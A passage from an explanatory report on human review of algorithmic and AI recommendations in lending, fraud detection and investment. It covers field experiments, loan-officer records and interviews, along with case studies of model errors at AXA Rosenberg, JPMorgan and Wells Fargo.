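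The bankers and the AI disagreed in 30 of every 100 cases. Each case was a yes-or-no question, so one of them had to be right. For the bankers to end up 3 points behind the AI, they must have been right in about 13 or 14 of those 30 cases, roughly what they would have got by tossing a coin. Because the bankers saw the AI's risk rating but not its recommendation, some may not have realised that they were disagreeing with it.

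The researchers selected ten loans to show to customers, using the bankers' most common advice on each. The AI and the bankers were both right about six of them. The other four were as follows.

| Loan | AI's advice | Bankers' advice after seeing the AI's rating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| €14,000 business loan to a self-employed borrower | Don't invest | Don't invest | Repaid |
| €12,000 to a care worker for credit card debt | Invest | Invest | Defaulted |
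| €5,000 to a care worker for renovations | Invest | Don't invest | Repaid |
| €30,000 to an engineer for renovations | Don't invest | Invest | Repaid |

The bankers corrected the AI's mistake about the engineer but made a new one about the second care worker. For the loan that defaulted, the AI's rating was "low risk" and the bankers' was "high risk", but the bankers still recommended the loan. When a reviewer's doubt changes the rating but not the recommendation, it does little for a customer who follows the recommendation.

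### What a banker's approval does to the customer

In the second stage, 130 of the bank's customers decided whether to invest €100 in each of the ten loans. They chose once on their own and again after receiving advice, and some received the real payoff from one of their decisions. The researchers randomly told them that the advice came from an AI, from a banker who had worked with an AI, or from a banker. The advice was the same in the last two cases, but in the last one the researchers did not mention that the banker had worked with an AI.

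Customers' final decisions matched the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when the advice came from the AI alone. The difference was 21 points for riskier loans, with no clear difference for safer ones. Not mentioning the AI's role made no significant difference, so customers were probably not responding to the idea that a banker and an AI make a stronger team.

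The descriptions of the advisers also differed in other ways. Customers read, for example, that the banker's commission gave him no reason to mislead them. Yang and colleagues therefore ran an online experiment with more similar descriptions and identical advice, and told everyone that the advice was right about 70% of the time. Among the 87 participants they analysed, a banker's involvement still raised agreement with the advice, by 7 points.

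Participants' beliefs about accuracy did not explain this. Before they learned who their adviser was, they had expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time. The researchers instead point to emotional trust, or comfort in relying on someone, which was higher with a banker among people who were unsure of their decisions. The evidence for this explanation is weaker because it comes from a questionnaire that participants completed after investing, and emotional trust was the only one of five possible explanations for which the predicted pattern was statistically significant.

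Following the advice more often benefited customers in the bank trial because most of the advice was good. But if people follow a banker because it feels more comfortable, they may do so just as readily when the advice is bad. The trial provides little direct evidence on this, because its main analyses don't separate good advice from bad. The AI and the bankers gave identical ratings and recommendations on four loans, but the advice on all four was correct. Customers followed it 79% of the time when it came with a banker and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone.

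Suppose these two percentages also hold for bad advice. Of every 100 wrong recommendations, customers would follow 68 if they came straight from the AI. If a banker corrected 10 of them first, customers would follow 79% of the remaining 90, or 71, so the review would increase the number of bad investments. The banker would have to correct about 14 of the 100 to offset the extra trust his involvement creates.

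Yang and colleagues warn that involving a human may lead to over-reliance when trust is misplaced. The customer can be a second check on the advice, particularly when she has the same facts as the banker. But if she is less careful because the banker approved it, and he approved it because the AI's output seemed confident, his involvement adds no check.

### When a machine replaces the underwriter

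The strongest field evidence against human discretion comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2021) studied one of America's ten largest car lenders, which introduced automated underwriting in 2013. The lender randomly assigned each application to the automated system or to a human underwriter. About two million applications from 4,000 dealerships led to 140,000 loans.

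The machine's loans earned a profit of about 29.1%, compared with 26.4% for the human underwriters' loans, a relative improvement of 10.2%. Their default rate was 1.6 percentage points (6.8%) lower, which implies that about 22% defaulted, compared with 23.5% of the underwriters' loans. Their interest rates were 0.44 percentage points higher.

The underwriters did especially badly near one of the lender's limits. High-risk borrowers needed an exception and paid a higher rate if the loan exceeded 125% of the car's value. Just below that limit, the underwriters' borrowers had lower credit scores, more debt relative to income and more past bankruptcies. The machine's loans in this range were 8 percentage points less likely to default within three years than the underwriters' loans. Jansen and colleagues think underwriters were trying to beat rival lenders to these deals, which would be a problem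 of incentives more than of judgment.

The machine's lead was also larger for complex loans, meaning those whose risk of default was hard to predict. Its profit was about 4.2 points higher than the underwriters' among borrowers with low credit scores and high debts, compared with 1.8 points higher among other borrowers. Defenders of human judgment might have hoped for the opposite, since they expect people to help most in hard cases.

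This experiment compares underwriters with a machine that replaces them. No underwriter saw the machine's decision and overrode it, so the results cannot show whether human review would have improved the machine's decisions. The experiment also measures profit only on the loans each side made, which leaves out any good borrowers that either side turned away.

### Which overrides help

Costello and colleagues found that discretion helped most with private firms that had little public presence, whereas Jansen and colleagues found that people did worst with complex borrowers. These results are compatible if the people in the two trials knew different things. A supplier takes a firm's orders, talks to its staff and hears rumours about it. A car-loan underwriter who receives an application from a dealership probably knows much less about the applicant, and so may have no advantage in cases that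 are hard for a model.

This explanation also fits the bankers in Yang and colleagues' study, who had the same seven facts as the AI and were right about half the time when they disagreed with it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that loan officers add more profit to an AI's recommendations when they collect and use more soft information, and less when tired or averse to algorithms.

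A reviewer is more likely to find useful new information if she knows where to look. Liu (2022), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, found that loan officers treated striking figures in a file as red flags that showed where to gather more soft information. The baker's dip in revenue could be one of these flags. The model has already counted the dip, so the reviewer adds little by marking him down for it, but if it prompts her to phone him, she learns about the burst pipe.

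A contradiction in the model's reasons can also be a warning sign, as it was for Wang and colleagues' evaluators. It justifies an override better than a general sense that the model is too harsh. When a model is rarely wrong, overrides based on vague doubts usually do more harm than good.

But well-informed reviewers can still make bad overrides. The suppliers may have known their contested customers well and still offered them more credit than was safe because they wanted the orders. Whether those overrides were harmful depends on whether the firm wanted fewer late payments or more sales. The car underwriters' cheap loans just below the 125% limit are harder to defend because they increased defaults and reduced the lender's profit.

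Information that is useful now may also become less so, and a phone call to the baker may stay useful longer than his written statement. Lu's research summary describes an experiment in which 59 professional evaluators assessed 1,000 microloan applications. The researchers varied the share of applicants who had used a language model from none to 75%. When 15% to 30% had used one, evaluators approved more qualified borrowers without an increase in defaults. At 60% to 75%, the applications were so similar in style that evaluators found them less informative, put in less effort and wrongly refused more people.

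### Why these trials rarely contain a hidden systematic error

None of the five studies reports testing whether reviewers could find a systematic error deliberately placed in the model. A lender could hardly agree to such a test, because real applicants would lose loans if, for example, researchers made its software ignore the second income of couples who apply jointly. The FCA's researchers could invent a flawed refusal in the laboratory because no applicant depended on it.

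A trial would have trouble detecting a model error that no one already knows about. In the slider experiment, both groups of lenders received scores from the same model. If that model underrated every firm in one trade, the error would mostly cancel out when the researchers compared the groups. It would affect the comparison only to the extent that lenders with the slider noticed and corrected it.

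Even then, the effect on the average might be tiny. If a fault made 2% of a model's outputs wrong and reviewers corrected a third of them, overall accuracy would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. The trial with the German bankers could not have detected such a change, since it could not rule out a loss of 8 points or a gain of 2. Researchers could look for the change in the affected group, but they would first need to suspect that the model was making errors there.

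Some faults, such as drift, take longer to appear than the two months the slider experiment lasted. Firms may also be more willing to test a model they trust. Credit2B's developers reported a 30% improvement in accuracy over competitors' models, and Lu called the microloan algorithm highly accurate. The gains in these trials therefore come mostly from correcting scattered mistakes, and could be larger or smaller where a model has a serious fault.

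The car-loan trial created one way to search for such a fault. It assigned applications at random to the machine or to human underwriters, so both should have received nearly the same mix of applicants. Suppose each had received 10,000 applications from couples, and the humans had approved 30% of them while the machine approved 20%. If the machine and the humans had approved other applicants at similar rates, the lender would have a strong reason to examine how the machine assessed couples. It could also check how the extra couples approved by the humans repaid their loans.

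## Loan records and interviews: how review works from day to day

Researchers arranged the conditions of the field experiments, most of which were short. A lender's own records also cover rushed mornings and the days before holidays. But it is harder to establish causes from these records, because nobody chose at random which reviewers could override the model.

### A lender that brought its loan officers back

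Chen and colleagues studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers made the lending decisions from 2016 to 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. Since then, the AI has made a recommendation and a loan officer has made the final decision.

The company brought people back for two reasons. Regulators had capped its interest rates at 24%, so the AI could no longer offset a high risk with a high rate. Competition was pushing the company towards a wider range of borrowers, for whom soft information probably matters more.

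The AI draws on more than 20,000 variables. It recommends granting or refusing the loan and, in either case, proposes a credit limit, an interest rate and a term. The company assigns each application at random to a loan officer. She spends about half an hour online with the applicant and the employee who took the application, then decides and records her reasons.

Chen and colleagues analysed 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024. On average, the officers were much more generous than the AI.

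| Average terms | AI's recommendation | Officers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Credit limit | 126,947 yuan | 161,846 yuan |
| Interest rate | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Term | 16.6 months | 24.6 months |

The AI had recommended refusing 60.9% of these loans, so the officers were often lending against its recommendation. This is the kind of override that the responsibility asymmetry should discourage most.

Their incentives help to explain this. The number of loans approved was a key performance measure, and a large screen in the meeting room showed everyone's progress in real time. Bad approvals also rarely led to visible losses. China has no personal bankruptcy, and the company's debt collectors may contact a borrower's relatives and business associates, so the company nearly always recovers at least the principal.

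### How to measure what an officer adds

Nobody can observe what a loan would have earned on the AI's terms, so Chen and colleagues estimate it. In their worked example, the AI recommended a limit of 100,000 yuan at 15.8%, but the officer granted 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan. The company earned 5,933 yuan after his payments were discounted for the time they took to arrive.

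For the comparison, they assume that a borrower with half the limit would have drawn half as much, 50,000 yuan, and repaid it on the same schedule. At the AI's interest rate, this smaller loan would have earned 3,491 yuan. The officer's contribution is the 2,442 yuan that the actual loan earned beyond this, or 2.44% of the amount actually drawn.

The estimate is more doubtful when the AI recommended refusal. Chen and colleagues assume that the company would have lent the money to other borrowers at the previous month's average rate, but they keep the original borrower's repayment record. If that borrower defaults, the hypothetical loan to others is also counted as losing money, even though the AI had advised against lending to him. This makes officers who wrongly override a refusal look better than they should. The distortion is probably small at this company because so few borrowers fail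 to repay the principal.

On these assumptions, the average loan earned 13,153 yuan on the officers' terms, about 9% more than the 12,109 yuan it earned on the AI's. But the officers reduced the profit on about 43% of loans.

Much of the average gain comes from lending more. When nearly everyone repays, a larger loan earns more as long as the interest exceeds the cost of funds. The gain may therefore mean that the AI's limits were too cautious, rather than that officers knew which borrowers deserved higher limits. The differences among the officers' own loans are better evidence of what they knew.

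### Soft information, favours and fatigue

Chen and colleagues used the officers' written comments and the company's records to find out when officers added more or less. The table converts their estimates into yuan for a borrower who draws 100,000 yuan.

| Feature of the loan | Share of loans | Difference in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrote a long comment | 25% | +370 |
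| Comment mentions support from the borrower's family | 13% | +460 |
| Comment explains a lawsuit or unusual cash flow | 15% | +440 |
| Comment discusses the prospects of the business | 14% | +220 |
| Existing client or acquaintance referred the borrower | 34% | +220 |
| Officer and borrower come from the same province | 5% | −1,000 |
| Application comes from a remote area | 13% | −600 |
| Officer has approved fewer loans than usual that day | 41% | −700 |
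| Borrower also has loans elsewhere | 38% | −1,470 |
| Officer requested documents the AI had already processed | 18% | −480 |
| Officer approved the loan at a peak hour | 26% | −230 |
| Officer approved the loan around a public holiday | 5% | −380 |

The useful comments explain a borrower's finances, as in the example of the baker's burst pipe. One officer noted that a borrower's debts had risen because he was renovating his home, and that the work was now finished. The AI's data would have included the debts, but perhaps not the reason for them.

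The losses from misaligned incentives were larger than the gains from most kinds of soft information. Officers may be lenient towards people from home, and officers who have fallen behind may approve loans too easily to catch up. Officers are also supposed to visit and monitor the employees who take applications, but remote areas are hard to reach, which makes it easier for those employees to describe a borrower inaccurately.

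The evidence on algorithm aversion is weaker because the researchers had to infer the aversion from officers' behaviour. They reason that the AI is better at assessing complicated borrowers with several lenders, so an officer who still makes large changes in these cases probably distrusts it. They also take a request for documents that the AI has already processed as a likely sign of distrust. At least one officer did distrust the model, telling the researchers that "we have better judgement than the model".

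But an officer might ask for bank statements because something looked odd. Raising the limit of a heavily indebted borrower may also be a bad idea whatever the officer thinks of the AI. The effect of requesting documents is no longer statistically significant when the researchers consider all the features together.

### Judging officers on quality as well as volume

On 1 July 2024 the company began formally evaluating its loan officers. The evaluation gave equal weight to the number of loans they approved and the default rate on their loans from the previous 12 months. Any payment more than ten days late counted as a default. Until then, loan quality had not been an explicit criterion.

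In the second half of the year, comments about family support and business prospects were associated with larger gains than before. Shared home provinces and remote areas no longer had a clear effect. Falling behind colleagues did more harm than before, as did the two signs of algorithm aversion. The harm from peak hours and holidays was statistically significant only after the change.

Chen and colleagues suggest that officers relied less on the AI once their pay depended more on loan quality. The new policy penalised officers for every default, whether or not the AI had recommended the loan. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, it raised the officer's penalty for any bad loan without adding one for going against advice. It therefore did not test the responsibility asymmetry, and the finding is not evidence against the ACPR's argument about liability, which might seem to predict that officers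 would rely on the AI more.

The comparison also has no control group. Around the same time, the company separated the loan department from the department that solicits applications, which could itself have reduced the pressure to approve weak borrowers.

### Eighteen minutes per application

*Attention Constraints and Financial Inclusion* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides more detailed evidence on attention. It covers 145,982 applications that 92 officers at a large Chinese bank reviewed between April 2013 and April 2014, and uses the bank's records of when officers received and decided each one. The study describes no model that recommended decisions, so it is evidence about how people ration attention, not about how they treat a model.

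Each file contained an application form of 10 to 20 pages, a credit report of about 10 pages and supporting documents that could run to hundreds of pages. The median review took 18 minutes, and a tenth of reviews took less than two and a half minutes. Officers decided roughly 19 applications a day and approved 34% of them.

They told the researchers that they used a few simple labels to decide how much time an applicant deserved. They assigned public employees and local residents a higher social status than other applicants, such as migrant workers. Home ownership and a certificate of stable income were among the signs of higher economic status.

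When workloads were in the busiest tenth rather than the least busy, reviewers spent 53% less time on applicants with low social status and 38% less on those with high status. The approval rate for the low-status group fell by 45% relative to its average, while the rate for the high-status group did not change significantly. Dividing applicants by economic status gave similar results.

Software assigned the applications and officers had no control over it, which makes it less likely that busy officers received worse ones. The results also held when Huang and colleagues used surges in applications from other provinces, which made an officer busier without changing the quality of the local applications she reviewed.

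Refusal is the natural choice for an officer with no time to read applications. Huang and colleagues estimate that the bank earned about 5.35% on a repaid loan after funding costs and lost about 60% on a default. Without further information, lending makes sense only if the risk of default is below 5.35/(5.35 + 60), or about 8%. An applicant whose group has a higher average risk needs someone to read his file and find that he is less risky than the group's average.

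A model's recommendation could become another such label. Suppose reading a refused file takes €30 worth of the reviewer's time, and one file in 40 contains a detail like the burst pipe that makes the loan worth €1,500. Reading a file is then worth €37.50 on average, so she reads them. If a backlog raises the value of her time to €50 per file, she should accept every refusal unread. She may do this even if she doesn't fear blame and trusts the model no more than before.

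That could even be the best policy for a bank that cannot hire more reviewers. Huang and colleagues similarly suggest that the officers they studied may have behaved rationally. The researchers had no data on defaults, so they could not tell how much the hurried decisions cost the bank, though the harm to creditworthy migrant workers is clearer.

### What override rates leave out

Published override rates are scarce and hard to compare. The 60.9% in Chen and colleagues' study is the share of approved loans that the AI had refused, not the share of its refusals that officers reversed. For every 100 approved loans, officers had reversed about 61 refusals. That would be 75% of the refusals they saw if they had let another 20 stand, but only 11% if they had let 500 stand.

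Nobody can tell which is closer to the truth, because Chinese privacy rules prevent the company from keeping information about rejected applications. Chen and colleagues argue that this does not affect their estimates, since the company told them that officers rarely reject an applicant whom the AI approves. The missing applications would then mostly be ones that both the officer and the AI rejected. But those are also the cases in which an officer might have accepted a wrong refusal by the AI.

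A yes-or-no count can also miss large changes. In the worked example, the AI and the officer both approved the loan, so the case would count as an acceptance even though she doubled the credit limit. Lenders that let reviewers set the terms would have to decide how big a change counts as an override.

American mortgages should be a good source of data on how often people override software, because most of them involve it. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, economists at Rice University and the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, report that lenders used one of two automated systems for about two thirds of the mortgages they made in 2023. The systems belong to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders.

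In *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025) compared the recommendations of underwriting software with lenders' decisions. They were studying discrimination, but their work also shows why a disagreement with the software is hard to interpret. In a 2021 version of the paper, they noted that lenders often impose tougher standards than the software does. So when a lender refuses an applicant whom the software approved, the reviewer may have used her own judgment or only applied the lender's stricter rule.

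Minority applicants were less likely to receive an automated approval, although the software did not consider race. Risk factors in the data explained most of the difference in refusals by lenders, but left a gap of 1 to 2 percentage points. Bhutta and colleagues used the software's recommendations to show that risk factors missing from their data explained at least part of this gap. Some of the unexplained refusals were therefore not due to prejudice, but a researcher who trusted every refusal because lenders know more could have missed real discrimination.

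Even with a complete count of overrides, a bank whose override rate fell from 10% to 5% could not tell whether its model had improved, its reviewers had become busier or its managers had started questioning overrides. Separate counts for refusals and approvals, along with review times, would narrow down the possibilities.

### What reviewers in German banks say they do

Interviews can reveal reasons that records omit. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) studied German consumer loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten interviewees worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors, researchers, and staff of the credit bureau Schufa and the financial supervisor BaFin.

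The lenders' systems followed rules set by managers and did not use machine learning, although some staff who worked with them called them AI. The output resembled a traffic light. Green meant front-desk staff should generally approve the loan, and red meant they should reject it. Yellow sent the application to a risk analyst, who could decide largely independently of the system.

The yellow light is similar to the "don't know" answer in McLaughlin and Spiess's theory because it gives the analyst no recommendation to defy. Earlier legal research described people who correct a system's mistakes or take over when it breaks down. Züger and colleagues call the second role resilience and propose widening it to include cases that a working system hands over because it is uncertain.

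They also propose a new role, "special case handling", for staff who recognise that the system cannot represent an applicant's situation and find another way to decide. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would begin in ten months and the payment would easily support him until then, but the rating system treated him simply as an applicant without an income.

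Another banker recalled a home loan for parents on parental leave. The system could not handle their circumstances, so a colleague suggested processing the whole application by hand. This was probably good for the parents, but the bank may never record a manual application as an override. If 50 branches do the same, the bank may make 50 sound decisions without its validators learning that the system mishandles parental leave.

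Some problems start before the system produces any output. Front-desk staff help customers fit their finances into the application form, and one expert complained that online forms have no space for free text. Customers who apply from home may have to notice and solve such problems themselves.

Personal experience can also lead reviewers to override too much. A business adviser described presenting a customer who seemed sound, but the credit department objected that the bank had once had a default in the same sector. One default is weak evidence about a whole sector, but rejecting a good customer because of it is relatively safe for the reviewer.

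A credit-risk expert insisted that "people make the decisions", whatever the rating. Interviews cannot confirm this, because Züger and colleagues chose people for their expertise, and experts are likely to remember the unusual cases in which their judgment mattered. They would have little to say about accepting 200 green lights in a row.

### Sixteen seconds per alert

Analysts who check payments can have far less time. IBM's Thomas Baudel (2023), in *In-the-loop / On-the-loop*, describes a process in which fixed rules generate 50,000 alerts from 1.5 million transactions a day. Analysts spend 16 seconds on each alert and discard about 90%. A second group spends about 20 minutes on each of the remaining 5,000. About 100 cases receive an in-depth investigation, and three or four turn out to be fraud.

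At that speed, an analyst in the first group could clear 1,800 alerts in an eight-hour day without breaks. About one alert in 14,000 leads to a detected fraud, so she would see one roughly every eight working days and would almost always be right to discard the alerts in between.

In Baudel's slides, machine learning discards 30% of the alerts, escalates 6% and leaves the other 64% for the first group, which cuts that group's workload by 36%. The slides give no figure for the frauds it discards by mistake.

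In its summary of Baudel's talk, Télécom Paris credited IBM with the finding that algorithms do harm below a threshold of 70% and human intervention does harm above a threshold of 80%. In his slides, however, Baudel attributes the lower threshold to a 2015 paper by Linda Onnasch and the upper one to Sandra Starke and Chris Baber, and to Green and colleagues. For IBM's work, he claims only that there is a small window between 70% and 80% in which people and algorithms can do better together.

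That work, which Baudel and four co-authors published in 2021 as *ObjectivAIze*, was an online experiment and did not involve fraud alerts. His slides illustrate the kind of decision with the example of using a Titanic passenger's sex and ticket class to guess whether they survived. Participants were right 72% of the time on their own and 76% of the time with recommendations that were right 75% of the time. However, wrong recommendations made their decisions 5% worse. Participants resisted wrong recommendations more when they had to ask to see recommendations.

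AFIA's *ObjectivAIze*, a set of slides from an October 2021 talk, adds that people who received recommendations that were right 80% of the time did about 2% worse than the algorithm alone. The slides present the failure below 70% as an assumption, not a result. The researchers hoped to apply their findings to financial compliance alerts later.

The thresholds also work badly for fraud alerts, because overall accuracy is a poor guide when one kind of case is very rare and very costly to miss. With three or four frauds in 50,000 alerts, a program that discarded every alert would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Under the 80% rule, people should not intervene, even though the program would catch no fraud.

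Baudel's more useful proposal is to divide the work by the algorithm's confidence in each case. The algorithm would decide alone when its confidence in either outcome is very high, people would decide when its confidence is lowest, and the two would work together in between. The curves he uses to illustrate this are idealised, so a bank would have to measure its own.

The bank needs correct answers that do not depend on the algorithm. In the ACPR's money-laundering workshop, staff kept labelling cases by hand alongside the model. This is valuable if they label cases without seeing the model's output, because seeing it partly shapes an analyst's labels. The sample should also include cases that the model would discard, or the bank will never find the frauds among them.

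*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) argues that such samples must also be random and recent. If fraud can change in unknown ways, old labels and current scores cannot give a meaningful guarantee about how many errors an automated process will make. Fresh random audits can, if the audited period resembles the next one. Slow investigations can therefore rule out otherwise feasible automation. Limiting the number of errors does not limit the money lost, because a missed transfer of €2 million counts the same as one of €20.

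## Investigated failures: systematic errors that people did not catch or correct

A lender's own records seldom show a systematic error, because the lender cannot record an error it has not noticed. Official investigators can sometimes reconstruct one afterwards, including who knew about it and when. They have done so for an investment manager, a bank's trading office, a mortgage lender and a digital bank. All four used conventional software or statistical models, not machine learning. Each fault takes only a few sentences to explain, but three of the four lasted more than two years.

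### AXA Rosenberg: a risk control that barely counted

AXA Rosenberg managed money for institutions. One of its companies, the Barr Rosenberg Research Center, maintained a quantitative model, which was the only tool the group's advisers used to make investment decisions. The main account of what went wrong is the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Corrected Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2011). The order settled the agency's charges against the firms, which neither admitted nor denied the findings.

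The model had three parts. The Alpha Model valued companies. The Risk Model measured risks specific to one company and common factor risks, which affected many companies that shared an industry, a country or a feature such as a high price relative to earnings. The Optimizer balanced value against risk and recommended a portfolio.

In April 2007 the research center introduced a new Risk Model. Some of its components sent their results to the Optimizer as percentages and others as decimals. The Optimizer should have converted the decimals, but two programmers had made a mistake in its code, so a risk of 12%, sent as 0.12, could count as 0.12%. The center's simulations before the launch did not detect the mistake, and nobody independent checked the programmers' work.

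Suppose, for illustration, that a portfolio full of oil shares has a common factor risk of 12% and a company-specific risk of 5%. If the two are independent, its total risk is √(12² + 5²), or 13%. A better-spread portfolio with risks of 4% and 5% has a total risk of √(4² + 5²), or 6.4%. If the common factor risks are entered as 0.12 and 0.04 instead of 12 and 4, both totals come out at 5.0%, and the calculation no longer shows that the second portfolio is safer.

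The advisers and their clients saw the model's outputs. An oil-heavy portfolio isn't obviously a mistake, since the model might have found that oil shares were cheap. But clients complained that their portfolios were performing badly and had too much money in certain industries, which described the symptom fairly precisely. Because of these complaints, a London team that reported to the group's chief investment officer was testing the model by early 2009.

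An employee of the research center was the first to find the error, in June 2009, while working on the next version of the Risk Model. He compared the new version with the one in use, noticed results he did not expect and traced them to the missing conversion. The comparison gave him a second answer to the same problem, which no client had.

### How an excuse became a concealment

The employee presented his finding to senior colleagues in late June and urged them to fix the error immediately. A senior official decided the correction should wait for the new Risk Model. He told those who knew to keep quiet, and when the employee asked whether to inform the chief investment officer, the official said no. In September 2011 the SEC (2011) charged the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, with securities fraud and identified him as that senior official.

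This put the employee in an odd position, because the London team was discussing its research with him. By August the team was close to finding the error, and in early September some of the center's staff admitted that it existed. On 24 September the Investment Committee approved a change to the model that would correct the error, although some of its members did not know the error existed. When a director asked about the model's poor performance in early October, the official replied that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

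The chief executive learned of the error in late November from an employee who felt compelled to report it. By then the firm had corrected the code, in September for American portfolios and by early November for the rest. Clients did not learn of it until 15 April 2010, more than nine months after the discovery and after SEC staff had arrived for an inspection. Outside economists later estimated that the error had cost 608 of the group's 1,421 client portfolios about $217 million, or roughly $357,000 each.

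Meanwhile, the firm told one client in July 2009 that market volatility was responsible for its poor performance, and in August it told a mutual fund client that the common factor controls were working. The first explanation was easy to give and hard for a client to refute because it was partly true. The SEC blamed the error for only part of the poor performance.

An adviser who blamed volatility in 2008 would have been rationalising at worst, because nobody at the firm yet knew of the error. A colleague who attended the June meeting and gave the same explanation a month later would have been deceiving the client, who could not have told the difference from the explanation alone. The SEC did not establish which of the people who spoke to clients knew of the error.

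The firm's rules should have prevented this, because they required staff to tell senior executives about any risk management failure that cost $25,000 or more. The eventual loss was over 8,000 times that amount. But only a small, informal group led by the official had full access to the code, and none of its members had compliance duties. The research center also made only rudimentary attempts to estimate the damage, which made it easier to keep treating the error as minor.

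The employee who found the error had expertise and evidence, and he spoke up. What he lacked for an effective challenge was influence.

### JPMorgan: a number that fell by half overnight

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested money that the bank had not lent out. In early 2012 its traders in London built up very large positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can repay their debts. The bank lost more than $6 billion. In 2013 the bank and a US Senate subcommittee published reports on how this happened.

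One of the office's main risk measures was value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose in a day on all but its worst days. In January 2012 the office switched to a new VaR model, and its calculated risk fell by 50% overnight. The Senate subcommittee described the model as having "flawed and untested components", according to Insider Monkey's digest of the Senate findings, *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. The man who had developed the model for the portfolio manager also operated it, and someone had to upload trading data by hand every day.

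A risk committee had approved the model, but the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculations. According to CFO magazine's summary of the bank's report, an internal group found that the work was done on spreadsheets and was "error prone".

According to the bank's report, one of the errors was in how the spreadsheet measured changes in rates. The modeller meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 90 to 110, the spreadsheet would show an increase of 10% (20 divided by 200) instead of 20% (20 divided by 100). The error halves every change, but the results still rise and fall at the right times, and none of them looks absurd.

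The bank thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR. The new model also used a different method, so this may not explain all of the overnight fall.

Anyone who received the risk reports could see the drop. A portfolio's risk does not halve overnight unless its positions change a lot, so the drop should have prompted questions about the calculation. But the office had long believed that the old model overstated its risk and wanted one that gave lower figures. People who expected a lower number could see the drop as evidence that the new model worked.

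Other measures indicated the opposite. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits in the first four months of 2012. Staff often responded by disputing the measure or getting the limit raised. According to Insider Monkey, a separate risk model correctly indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, but a key risk manager in the office dismissed it.

Each objection may have sounded reasonable, since most risk measures have known weaknesses. The problem is making the objections one at a time. If three measures each give a false alarm 20% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three give a false alarm together is 0.2³, or 0.8%. The office's measures drew on some of the same market data, so the true chance would be higher, but several alarms together still deserve more weight than they get when each is dismissed separately.

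The people who should have questioned this were badly placed to do so. The office's risk committee met infrequently, and some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge what the office was doing. The chief risk officer, appointed in early 2012, was still learning the job while the traders were building the positions, CFO reports. The ACPR described a similar pressure, but here the risk managers were reluctant to confront colleagues with a profitable business, and the faulty model happened to support those colleagues.

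Mounting losses forced the bank to re-examine the model. It had already decided to return to the old one when it found the division error. Its main supervisor later called the way the bank had introduced the new model "shocking".

### Wells Fargo: a repair that didn't work

A mortgage modification changes the terms of a loan, such as by lowering the payments, so that a struggling borrower can keep their home. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022), faulty formulas overstated the attorneys' fees that Wells Fargo used in evaluating applications from at least 2011 until April 2018. As a result, some borrowers who qualified for a modification never received an offer. Wells Fargo settled without admitting or denying these findings.

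The order does not set out the formulas, but a simplified example shows why such an error is hard to spot. Suppose a tool offers a modification only if the debt, including legal fees, is below $204,000. A borrower who owes $200,000 plus $3,000 in fees qualifies. If the tool puts the fees at $5,000, her total becomes $205,000 and she no longer qualifies. A reviewer would see a plausible fee and a correctly applied limit. The reviewer would have to compare the fee with the lawyers' invoices to find the error, and would have no particular reason to do so.

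The CFPB did not record whether anyone at the bank reviewed individual refusals, but it did find that people examined the calculation. The bank noticed the problem in late 2013, investigated it and concluded that it did not affect borrowers' chances of getting a modification. The bank also tried to correct the fees, but in March 2018 it discovered that the correction had failed and that it was still turning away borrowers who should have received an offer.

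The bank wrongly believed that the error was harmless and that it had been fixed. The first belief may have encouraged the second, because people who think a fault is harmless have little reason to check carefully that they have fixed it. Recalculating past refusals with the correct fees would have tested both beliefs. Nothing in the order suggests that the staff who reached the wrong conclusion in 2013 were hiding anything, and it does not establish whether they were careless, rushed or too ready to accept a comforting answer.

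The bank's estimates of the harm kept growing after 2018. It first disclosed that it had wrongly refused 625 borrowers. Reuters' *Wells Fargo says internal error caused more home foreclosures than expected* reports that an expanded review raised this to 870, of whom 545 had lost their homes. *Wells Fargo Revises Estimate*, by the plaintiffs' law firm Gibbs Law Group, quotes the bank's filing, links these cases to foreclosure attorneys' fees, and says the bank had set aside only $8 million for compensation. By 2022 the CFPB put the number of affected accounts at about 3,200 and the compensation at $77.2 million, or about $24,000 per account. These counts may not all cover the same outcomes.

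Foreclosures can also hide a wrong refusal. Unlike a lender that turns down a new applicant, a lender that refuses to modify an existing mortgage sees what happens to the borrower, but its refusal helps cause that outcome. A borrower who could have afforded the modified payments may fail to make the original ones and lose her home, which makes the refusal look correct in the bank's records.

The same order describes an error that was much easier to recognise. Between July 2013 and September 2018, Wells Fargo failed to offer modifications to about 190 borrowers because it had wrongly identified them as dead. One phone call would have revealed the mistake in any of these cases. But the bank did not assess the eligibility of people it believed had died, so the mistake also prevented the review in which somebody might have noticed it.

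In one practice covered by the order, employees clearly did review software output, examining deposit accounts that an automated fraud detection system had flagged. Until October 2016, when the bank believed that a deposit was fraudulent, it typically froze all the customer's accounts and not just the suspect money. More than one million customers lost access to their funds, for at least two weeks on average. The CFPB did not say how often the bank's suspicions were right. The harm it described came from how broadly the bank froze accounts, which human review did not limit.

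### Starling: the alerts that never arrived

Banks must not provide services to people under financial sanctions. They use software to compare customers' details with official lists. When the software finds a possible match, an analyst decides whether the customer is the person on the list. As with money-laundering alerts, the analyst never sees the cases the software misses.

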